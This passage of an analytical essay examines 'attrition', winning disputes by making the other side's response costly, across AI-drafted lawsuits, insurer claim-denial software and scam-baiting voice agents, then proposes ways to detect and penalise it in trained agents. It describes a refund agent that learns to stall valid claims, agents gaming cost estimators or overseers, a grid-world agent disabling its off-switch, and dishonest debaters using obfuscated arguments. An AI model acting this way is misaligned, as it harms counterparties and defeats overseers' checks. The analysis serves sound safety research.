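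Several findings suggest that AI contributed to the rise. The self-represented share had been stable for about 20 years before it rose. It rose in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where the main task is writing a clear account of what happened, but hardly at all in areas such as patents. All but six states had more self-represented cases in 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022. In a sample of 1,600 complaints, the share with AI-generated text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026.

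But ChatGPT became available everywhere at once, so there is no group of courts without it to compare against. Shah and Levy say they have not identified a causal effect. They also found at least one local explanation unrelated to drafting. Vermont had an unusually large increase because a group of immigration litigants had chosen its court for strategic reasons. Leaving Vermont out doesn't change the overall results.

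The text detector can also be criticized. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* warns that such tools disproportionately flag writing by people whose first language isn't English. It also cites a study in which paraphrasing reduced detection from 70.3% to 4.6%. Shah and Levy's detector produced only one false alarm in 800 complaints from before the AI period. This suggests that false alarms are rare, unless the people who now sue without lawyers write differently from those who did so before.

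It is easy to attribute a rise in court cases to AI too soon. Civil cases in state courts, for example, increased from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, about 11%, mainly because of contract disputes, according to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*. A researcher at the National Center for State Courts told Law360 that nobody knew whether AI was responsible. In federal courts, about 1% of complaints that year were AI-written. If the share was similar in state courts, AI-written complaints can't explain much of the increase.

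### Floods of sincere claims

A large number of claims can overload a court without being attrition. Most people who sue want to win, and they would still file if the court and the defendant could respond without effort or expense. They would probably prefer that, because they would get an answer sooner. Under the working test, the burden is a side effect of their claims rather than the reason they benefit from filing.

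The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* temporarily stopped accepting stories in 2023 after submissions rose to five times their usual number, an increase it attributed to language models. The people sending the stories wanted to be published, so the closure didn't help them. Shah and Levy point out that a magazine can at least hire more editors or turn writers away. Federal courts can't simply refuse cases, and only Congress can create more permanent judgeships.

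Public bodies that have to read whatever people send them are in a similar position. In November 2025, the Guardian reported on Objector, a British service that used AI to write objections to planning applications for £45. Delay alone can help an objector, because a developer with a loan pays interest while the council reads. A neighbour who sends twenty weak objections in the hope that the developer will run out of money is using attrition, but the council may find it hard to tell that neighbour from one who sincerely thinks the building is too tall.

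There is a strong argument that AI drafting mostly reduces attrition. About 75% of the 20 million civil cases filed in the United States each year involve at least one party without a lawyer, according to Stanford Law School's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* (2025). Many of these cases concern evictions, debts or foreclosures, where the outcome matters a great deal to the person involved. People without lawyers do worse than people with them, even in the same type of case and the same court. Many defendants never respond and lose by default.

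Suppose a debt collector sues someone for $1,000, and the defendant has a 40% chance of defeating the claim. Responding is worth $400 on average. If a lawyer charges $600, the defendant is better off ignoring the lawsuit and losing. If a chatbot can help write a response in an evening, using perhaps $50 worth of the defendant's time, the defendant should fight. The collector used to win this case partly because responding was expensive, and now it has to win on the merits.

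Debt collectors win some defective cases by default. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt collection cases in which a Los Angeles court had granted default judgment. They found that the court should not have granted judgment in 4% of the cases because of serious defects, and that it awarded too much in another 10%. A defendant who responded could have pointed out these problems.

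Supporters of easier access can also argue that high costs were never a fair way to limit lawsuits, because they deter poor people with good claims more than rich people with bad ones. The remedy for a shortage of judges is more capacity or faster reviews, and AI can help with that too. Worledge and colleagues found that an AI assistant reduced reviewers' errors by up to 62% and the time they took by up to 34%.

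Some judges, including a federal judge named Braswell, find AI-assisted cases easier to rule on, even if there are more of them, according to *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026). A clear ten-page complaint can take less time to read than three confused handwritten pages. This would lower the cost ratio of each filing even as the number of filings rises.

There are two serious objections. One is that a chatbot can hurt the person using it. If the insurer's account is right, Dela Torre gave up correct professional advice and spent over a year on claims she had already signed away. The other is that the argument is strongest for people defending themselves, but the growth in federal court has been among plaintiffs. Shah and Levy found that cases with a self-represented plaintiff nearly doubled, while those with a self-represented defendant fell slightly. Most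 debt and eviction cases are in state courts, so the federal figures can't show whether chatbots are helping people defend themselves there.

Self-represented federal cases take as long to finish as they did before, and their outcomes have changed little. If the new lawsuits were mostly hopeless, judges would probably be dismissing them sooner or more often. But self-represented litigants already lost more often than others, so matching earlier outcomes is a low standard.

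### When software helps to refuse

The same imbalance can favour a company that receives claims. An insurer can reject a claim in seconds, while a patient who appeals must collect medical records, write letters and wait, often while ill.

In November 2023, the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, over a program called nH Predict. The program predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing them with millions of earlier patients. The families allege that UnitedHealth used these predictions to cut off payment for nursing care, overriding patients' doctors. One of the two patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to the lawsuit, his family paid about $150,000 for his care after UnitedHealth stopped paying.

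The families claim that only about 0.2% of patients appeal these refusals, that more than 90% of appeals succeed, and that the company knew this and relied on it.

UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It describes the program as a guide that helps families and care providers plan, and says it bases its decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims but allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty to act in good faith to continue. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true.

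Even if both figures are right, they don't show that 90% of refusals were wrong. Out of 10,000 refusals, 20 would be appealed and 18 of those appeals would succeed. If the 20 were a random sample, about 8,980 of the other 9,980 refusals would also be wrong. But people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so the real number could be much lower.

Broader data suggest that the pattern is real but that the 0.2% figure is unusually low. KFF, a health research organisation, found that patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of private Medicare plans' refusals of advance approval in 2023. Insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals that were appealed. A government audit covering 2014 to 2016 found that only 1% of refusals were appealed, and that 75% of those appeals succeeded. These figures cover many kinds of care and many insurers, so they can't confirm or disprove the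 claims about nH Predict.

If a patient with a valid claim doesn't appeal because appealing is too hard, the money the insurer saves is a gain from attrition under the working test, even if nobody planned it. The lawsuit claims that managers expected staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the program's prediction. If the allegations are true, managers chose the tactic. The program only predicted lengths of stay, and nobody has shown that it learned which patients would give up.

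There is stronger evidence that another insurer, Cigna, considered the burden of appealing. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that a Cigna system picked out claims to refuse and doctors then signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. When Cigna was deciding whether to add a test to the system, it estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal. Cigna replied that the system speeds up payments to doctors and applies only after treatment, so nobody is refused care. The software could be simple because it only had to match a diagnosis against a list.

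If an insurer trained an agent to reduce its final payouts, after any appeals, the result would be like the refund agent in the kettle dispute, but with much more at stake. The agent could learn to refuse people who were old, ill or bad at paperwork. There is no public evidence that an insurer has done this.

Patients now use software too. Free services such as Fight Health Insurance draft appeal letters from a refusal notice and a few details. To an insurer's staff, a large number of these letters may look like the mass of documents that Nippon Life received. But if an appeal succeeds because the treatment was covered all along, the patient has won on the merits.

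### Agents built to waste time

Some companies use attrition openly. In November 2024, the British phone company O2 introduced Daisy, an AI voice agent that sounds like a chatty grandmother. O2 added her phone numbers to lists that scammers use to find victims. When scammers call, Daisy talks about her family and her knitting, struggles with her computer and gives out false bank details.

O2 designed this agent solely to impose costs on its targets, so the agent is using attrition on instruction. Few people would feel sorry for those targets.

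O2 reported that Daisy had kept some scammers on the phone for as long as 40 minutes, but it did not publish an average or show that fraud had fallen. If a typical call lasted 20 minutes, it would take 24 calls to occupy one scammer for an eight-hour day, and 12,000 calls a day to occupy a call centre of 500 people. Daisy can take many calls at once, so the amount of time she can waste is limited by how many scammers dial her numbers. The campaign also taught the public about phone fraud, which didn't depend on wasting scammers' time.

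Lenny, a much simpler program, has been studied more carefully. It plays 16 recordings of a confused old man in order, starting the next one whenever the caller stops talking. In 2017, Sahin, Relieu and Francillon analysed 200 of its calls with telemarketers and scammers, which lasted just over ten minutes on average. Few callers said they had noticed they were talking to a recording. Lenny doesn't understand anything callers say, which suggests that an agent needs very little skill to use up the time of someone who hopes to gain something by staying on the line.

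That hope also limits the tactic, because a scammer who hangs up loses only the chance to steal from this particular victim, whereas a patient who stops appealing loses the money for treatment. Scammers can therefore give up sooner on anyone who rambles, which might spare some real elderly people. They can also have their own voice agents handle the calls, so that each minute with Daisy would cost them only a few cents.

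## How attrition could be detected and penalised in training

O2 announced that Daisy's purpose was to waste scammers' time. The developer of an agent trained to win disputes would have no such statement to go on, and would have to work out from the agent's behaviour whether it relies on attrition. To apply the working test, the developer can rerun a simulated dispute and change only how much time, effort or money the counterparty needs to respond.

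### Changing only the cost of replying

Suppose the kettle firm's developer takes 100 valid $80 claims and has the trained agent handle each one twice. In one version, the simulated customer can reply for free. In the other, each reply costs $15, and customers quit when continuing no longer seems worthwhile. The receipts, the fault and the warranty are the same in both, so the merits of each claim don't change.

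If replies are free, the agent pays all 100 claims. If each reply costs $15, it pays only 30 and keeps $5,600. Even one reasonable request for a receipt puts a few people off, so the developer also runs a simple reference agent that asks once and then pays. If the reference agent keeps $320 because four customers give up, the other $5,280 of the $5,600 comes from the trained agent's extra demands.

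The developer should compare behaviour as well as winnings. An agent that asks for one document when replies are free and six when they cost $15 has learned to adjust its demands to the customer's costs. An agent that asks for six either way may only have a habit that happens to increase its winnings. Customers lose just as much to either agent, and further training would reinforce both behaviours. Liang and Xu found that winnings can also vary with the cost of replying when the number of messages doesn't.

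It also helps to vary what the agent can observe about the customer while keeping the time and effort of replying the same. For example, the simulated customer might mention a twelve-hour shift in only some runs. If the agent asks for more documents in those runs, it is reacting to signs that the customer is short of time. It would be weaker evidence if the agent only mentioned the shift in its written reasoning, because Cosentino and colleagues found that models could describe a counterparty's priorities accurately and still fail to profit from them.

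A simulation is reliable only if its customers behave like real ones, and an agent may behave better if it can tell that it is being tested. A firm could check the results with real customers, for example by giving a random half of its claimants a helper who fills in the forms. If more valid claims succeed with a helper, the difference measures how much the firm was keeping through attrition. Someone would have to check that a sample of the claims is valid, because easier forms also attract more fraudulent claims.

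### Warning signs and false alarms

Nobody can run a real dispute twice, so developers would also want signs that they can read off an ordinary transcript.

The most obvious sign of attrition is a high ratio of the costs an agent imposes to the costs it bears, but legitimate requests can have a high ratio too. An injured customer may cause a month of work by writing one sentence asking a manufacturer for its safety tests, and those tests may be the only way to prove the claim. LegalSim's exploit score had another flaw, because it rose whenever an agent's own costs fell.

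Repeated demands are another sign of attrition, but honest parties also repeat themselves. A tenant without heating may write to the landlord every Monday because nobody has answered. Counting only the demands that follow a full answer would avoid penalising the tenant, but someone then has to decide what a full answer is. An agent can also avoid a simple check for repetition by rewording its demand, as the negotiator that Lewis and colleagues trained tended to do.

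A program could also flag filings that contain no new fact, argument or offer. This would wrongly flag many honest people who represent themselves, because they may not know which of their points matter and so repeat all of them. An agent could avoid being flagged by adding one trivial fact to each filing.

If attrition is rare, false alarms can outnumber correct flags. Suppose 20 disputes in 1,000 involve attrition, and a sign catches 80% of those but also flags 10% of honest disputes. It would flag 16 disputes that involve attrition and 98 that don't, so only 14% of the flags would be correct. Signs like these are useful for choosing which disputes to examine closely, but not for deciding who is at fault.

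If the signs of attrition were put directly into the reward, the agent would probably learn to avoid the signs while still using the tactic. For the same reason, developers should keep some versions of the varied-cost experiment out of training and use them only for auditing.

### A penalty for excess cost

A penalty should apply only to costs beyond what the dispute requires:

score = outcome − λ × (imposed cost − warranted cost)

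The outcome is what the agent wins. The imposed cost is what the counterparty bears, and the warranted cost is what it would have borne to settle the matter on its merits. All three are fractions of the amount in dispute. The excess cost is the imposed cost minus the warranted cost, or zero if the imposed cost is lower. The developer chooses λ, which sets how heavily the excess cost counts.

Suppose the warranted cost is 0.2. A fair tactic wins 0.6 and imposes exactly that cost, so it scores 0.6 whatever λ is. A stalling tactic wins 0.8 but imposes a cost of 0.9, so it scores

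0.8 − λ × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.8 − 0.7λ.

The two scores are equal when λ = 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29. With a smaller λ, training still favours stalling. With λ at 0.5, stalling scores 0.45 and the fair tactic scores higher. Setting λ to 1 makes a dollar of needless cost to the counterparty count as much as a dollar lost by the agent. This corrects the problem Shavell described, in which people ignore the other side's legal costs when they decide to sue.

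The formula penalises attrition too little when people give up early. In the refund agent's practice runs, three customers quit when it asked for the same receipt a third time. Each had replied twice, at a cost of $15 per reply, and one of those replies was warranted. The excess cost was therefore $15, or 0.19 of the $80. With λ at 1, driving the customer away would score 1 − 0.19 = 0.81, while paying a valid claim would score 0. Paying would score higher only if λ were above 5.3. A tactic that made people quit sooner would be penalised even less.

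The developer can fix this by counting a valid claim that the customer abandons in the imposed cost. The excess is then 1.19, and the agent scores −0.19 for driving the customer away.

### Deciding what cost is warranted

In a simulation, the designer knows the merits and can estimate the warranted cost with a version of the working test. The agent practises against customers who can reply for free, and it loses a little reward for each message it sends, so it has no reason to ask for anything that doesn't help it on the merits. The designer then adds up what the remaining requests would cost an ordinary customer to answer.

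In a real dispute, somebody has to make a judgement. The firm benefits from a high estimate and the customer from a low one, so neither should be in charge of it. An independent claims handler could do it, or another model that has learned from such people's decisions, but an agent in training might find ways to influence either:

- It could exaggerate the difficulty of the case. If it marks every claim as possible fraud and the estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the stalling tactic's excess cost shrinks to 0.2. λ would then have to be above 1, instead of 0.29, to make stalling unprofitable.
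- It could split one unreasonable demand into ten that each seem reasonable. The estimate should therefore cover the whole dispute.
- It could shift the burden to something nobody measures, such as taking a week over each reply.

Counterparties have an incentive to cheat too, by claiming that a five-minute reply took an afternoon.

Honest mistakes in estimating the warranted cost can also distort training. Suppose a thorough agent wins 0.75 at a cost of 0.6, all of it necessary because the evidence is hard to find. If the estimator puts the warranted cost at only 0.2, then with λ at 0.5 the agent scores 0.55. An agent that gave up on the evidence and settled for 0.6 would score higher, so training would teach the thorough agent to give up.

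### Penalties for side effects

Nobody seems to have published a penalty of this kind designed for disputes. The closest research is on side effects, which are harms an agent causes while pursuing its goal because the reward doesn't account for them.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalised an agent for making situations harder to reach, for example by breaking something that it could not repair. Attainable utility preservation, a later method, gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalises actions that change how well it could pursue them:

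penalty = sum over the extra goals of |Q(action) − Q(doing nothing)|

Here Q is how well the agent could still do on one of the extra goals after taking the action. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses.

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) reports tests in five small grid worlds. An ordinary agent failed three of them by pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person and disabling its own off-switch. The agent with the new penalty passed all five, and one with the 2018 penalty passed three. In one of the two tests it failed, the agent with the 2018 penalty rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward and put the vase back to be smashed, because this brought the world closer to how it would have been if the agent had done nothing.

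Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) found in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* that a single randomly generated extra goal was enough for an agent to avoid many side effects in more complicated worlds.

The method fits the kettle dispute poorly for two reasons. It measures changes in the agent's own abilities, which a customer's wasted evening doesn't affect. It also treats doing nothing as harmless, but a firm that does nothing about a claim is stalling. A version for disputes would have to compare each action with a prompt answer on the merits.

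Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, remove the first of these limits. Their method replaces the agent's own abilities with scores from any set of overseers, which could include a program that estimates how much work a message will cause. The agent still has to compare each action with a safe alternative. The method applies when the agent chooses an action, so it doesn't require retraining, and it adjusts λ after each result:

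new λ = old λ + step size × (violation − target rate)

A violation counts as 1 and a clean result as 0. This example uses the fair and stalling tactics from before, with λ starting at 0, a step size of 0.1 and a target of one violation in 20 disputes.

1. The agent stalls in the first dispute, and λ rises by 0.1 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.095.
2. It stalls three more times, because λ is still just under the threshold of 0.29. After the fourth violation λ is 0.38.
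3. The fair tactic now scores higher. Each clean dispute lowers λ by 0.005, so after 19 of them it is back at 0.285.
4. The agent stalls once, λ returns to 0.38 and the cycle repeats.

The agent ends up stalling in one dispute in 20, as specified. The method doesn't require anyone to know the threshold in advance, but it only limits stalling to a chosen rate, and someone has to recognise each violation afterwards. Overman and Bayati tested the method on programming tasks, with a deliberately misaligned agent under weaker overseers, and on text games that reward unethical behaviour. In both, violations occurred at close to the target rate.

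### Counting the effect on others

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to penalising attrition because it adds other agents' results to an agent's reward, weighted by a "caring coefficient".

In one experiment, two agents each had to build a box in a workshop with only one key. The first agent learned, while the second followed fixed rules. Each step deducted one point, and an agent that could never get the key lost 100 points.

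| Caring coefficient | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

When the first agent gave almost no weight to the second agent's points, it left without returning the key. Returning the key lost the first agent one point and saved the second 90, so any weight above 1/90 was enough to make the first agent return it. With a weight above 1, the first agent also let the second go first, which only moved eight points from the first agent to the second.

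In another experiment, an agent that cared ten times as much about a garden's owner as about itself gave up 50 points to build a fence. The fence protected the garden but forced a third agent to take a longer route. Too much concern for one party can leave everyone else worse off, including whoever the agent works for.

In a dispute, this reward should count only the customer's burden of responding and any valid claim the customer abandons. If it counted all of the customer's gains and losses, then with a coefficient of 1 the firm's agent would get the same reward whichever side got the $80, even when the claim was bogus.

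Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that an agent may avoid finishing its task if its effect on others is counted only at the end. In a dispute, that scoring would reward stalling. They prove that the problem disappears if the agent is penalised for every step, future rewards are not discounted and finishing is possible. Penalising each burden as it arises would also solve it.

They also note that someone could use the same method to make an agent harm others. LegalSim's reward for burdening an opponent was in effect a negative caring coefficient.

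The agent also needs to know what its messages cost other people. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman's *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) has the agent estimate this by imagining itself in the other's position and applying its own rewards. That could work between two similar robots, but a refund agent that put itself in the customer's place would conclude that another reply costs the customer $0.05, when it costs $15.

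### Changing the contest

Developers can also reduce the reward for attrition by changing the agent's training environment. One option is to train the agent with partners that can walk away, which is how Liu and colleagues' buyer learned to moderate its demands. But when a kettle customer walks away, the firm is $80 better off, so the developer would also have to send every abandoned claim to a reviewer and score the agent as having lost if the claim was valid.

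Another option is to penalise the agent for each request it makes. Deducting the customer's $15 from the agent's reward each time would bring the penalty for six requests to $90, more than the $80 it could keep. The deduction isn't paid to customers in training, so they have no incentive to prolong the conversation to collect it. However, the penalty would also apply to necessary requests, and exempting those would again require estimating the warranted cost.

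Penalising both sides equally for delay can backfire, because in the bargaining models the more patient side gets its power from the losses that waiting causes.

A program could also check messages before they reach the other side. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, built a layer that compares agents' messages with the rules of a negotiation and repairs or stops those that break them. In 30 trials per condition, structured rules raised the share of successful negotiations from about 97% to 100% with one model and from about 93% to 100% with another. Those gains are one extra deal for the first model and two for the second, which could be chance. The checks also made results less variable. Nobody has tried such a layer against attrition, but it could stop a fourth request for the same receipt before the customer reads it.

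### Debates that an honest side can afford

Computer scientists have tried to design contests in which honest participants provably don't face excessive burdens. They study AI debate, a 2018 proposal for supervising models whose work is too complicated for people to check. Two models argue about whether an answer is correct, and a person judges after looking at only a small part of the argument.

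Dishonest debaters can exploit the effort it takes to refute them. For example, a quick test can show that the product of two huge primes has factors, but nobody knows a practical way to find them. A dishonest debater says such a number is prime, divides the range of possible factors into ten parts, and claims separately that each part contains none. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. It is attrition under the working test because it would fail at once if searching took no effort.

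*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by having one debater write out every step of the argument. The other debater picks a single step, and the judge checks only that one. The theorems assume that there is a complete argument a person could check given enough time, and that the debaters can predict how people would judge each step. If the argument takes T steps to carry out, the honest debater needs about T × log T steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For a million-step argument, that is roughly 20 times as many steps as the argument itself, ignoring a constant factor. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

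This version treats human judgement as perfectly consistent. Another theorem allows judges to vary, provided that a small change in how they tend to answer changes the final result by at most K times as much. The honest side then wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises that probability. The number of human answers needed depends on K and not on T, but it can be very large. With the constants in the published protocol, settling one disputed step would take about 20 million answers even if K were 1. Those constants were probably chosen to simplify the proof, and a computer-checked version uses different ones.

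Writing out every step is also a burden. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), a prover instead breaks its claim into a few parts, and an estimator gives the probability that each part is true. The prover then picks a part where it thinks the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that part. If one of ten parts is false and neither side can tell which, the estimator doesn't have to find it. It can give each part a 90% chance of being true, and the prover will struggle to show that any of these estimates is badly wrong.

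The theorem has two halves:

- An honest prover can secure a positive expected reward against any estimator. This assumes that it can answer every part correctly and that its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the chance of each part being wrong have only a limited effect on the conclusion.
- For any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward low, even if the argument is unstable. It needs more computation than the prover, by a factor that includes 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts. That is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten, so the parts have to be few.

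An earlier version defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem. A revision in July 2026 corrected it.

The estimator's guarantee holds only on average across questions, and the right strategy depends on what the prover does. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improves on both points with a simpler rule. The first debater, Alice, breaks her claim into parts and says which are true. Her opponent, Bob, can win at once by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he picks a part at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of her argument, and the debate continues on that part.

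Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of published studies support a drug, but fewer than half do. Then she has wrongly listed at least a sixth of all the studies as supporting it, which is a quarter of those on her list. If Bob checks one study from her list at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of finding an error. If she claims only 50 studies out of 99, a single error could reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol can reject that argument for being too sensitive to a single error.

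If the chance of picking a false part is at least one in four at each level and the debate has three levels, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim in each debate. Over 300 debates, the chance of catching it at least once is over 99%. Checking everything would mean looking at 99³, or about 970,000, items. The guarantee covers every individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. This assumes that an honest Alice can find a stable argument and answer its parts. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that can use human judgement only by asking questions can do substantially better.

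Both protocols penalise some honest arguments. A valid proof with 50 essential steps would fail if any one step were wrong, so it is as sensitive as an argument can be. The person making it would be penalised despite being honest, like the injured customer whose request for safety tests sets off an alarm.

Another approach, in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), has a single prover convince the checker, so there is no opponent to wear out.

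A court or claims department could also use random checks. A defendant who receives 400 invoices could check 20 chosen at random, and the whole claim could be rejected if any proved false. If 10% of the invoices were false, this would catch at least one 88% of the time, for a twentieth of the work. The theorems are less useful for refunds or settlements, because they limit how much computation an honest side needs to show that an answer is right, not how long a customer waits for the money.

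### What developers ask of their models

Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave, and use them in training. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that in negotiations Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" but should not represent that party's interests. Claude should also be courteous to other AI agents that are courteous in return, and may treat hostile ones with suspicion. The document adds that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with.

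The kettle customer would have stronger protection than an opponent in a negotiation, because a customer talking to the firm's agent is what Anthropic calls a user. A firm can restrict what Claude does for its users but can't turn Claude against their basic interests. Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and should not help a firm break consumer protection law. Asking for the same receipt six times to defeat a valid claim seems clearly to violate these rules. Claude might not recognise the tactic, though, because Anthropic also wants it to assume that unexplained instructions have a plausible business reason.

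Someone who receives a stream of legal documents from a Claude user is protected only by Claude's general duty to be honest and considerate. The passage on negotiation doesn't mention delay, repetition or the cost of replying. The documents could together ruin the recipient even if each one was honest and polite.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'. It lists preventing serious harm to "users or others" as one of its goals, and the rules that nobody can override mainly concern catastrophic risks, physical harm and breaking the law. An instruction to ask for more paperwork would probably not reach that threshold. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes changes made in August 2026 on matters such as teenagers and false premises, but none concerning counterparties.

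OpenAI's reason for keeping such limits narrow appears in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which argues that if the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would become a judge of morality on a very broad scale. That is a fair concern, since a model that refused to send a third demand letter would sometimes be letting down a tenant with no heating. But OpenAI's approach leaves most decisions about attrition to the firm using the model, which may be the side that profits from it.

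Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as intended. A customer that trained a model further on dispute outcomes might also weaken any consideration for the other side that the developer had taught it.

### Would a penalised agent let its user down?

The main objection to a penalty is that people want an agent that wins for them. In the earlier example, attrition yields the firm 0.8 and the other tactic yields 0.6. If the firm's competitors use agents trained without a penalty, it may feel it has to do the same. A customer may be even worse off if their agent avoids attrition and the firm's agent doesn't.

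However, the penalty would leave much of an agent's negotiating skill intact. Liu and colleagues' trained buyer, for example, did well against sellers who lost nothing by replying, so a penalty for placing excessive burdens on the other side would not have reduced its gains.

An agent that doesn't stall can still be good at resisting stalling by others. If the kettle customer's own agent can find the receipt and answer for $0.10 a round, six rounds cost $0.60 and the customer collects the $80. The estimate of warranted cost can also take the other side's conduct into account, so that a fifth letter doesn't count as excessive when the firm has ignored four.

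These replies don't help a firm that would lose money by giving up stalling. It might accept a rule that also bound its opponents, because two evenly matched agents in a war of attrition would, on average, spend as much between them as the prize is worth. Each side would still gain most if it alone were exempt, so developers can't solve this alone. A court, regulator or online marketplace would have to apply the rule to everyone, and courts have found it hard to punish filings that are each barely defensible.

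A harder case is a person who has a good claim but needs the threat of legal costs to get a settlement. Rosenberg and Shavell's plaintiff with the $300 claim gets a settlement only because a defence would cost the defendant $200. If the estimator counts that $200 as warranted by a good claim, an agent trained with the penalty can still press for the settlement. Otherwise, the agent may drop the case and the defendant will keep the money.
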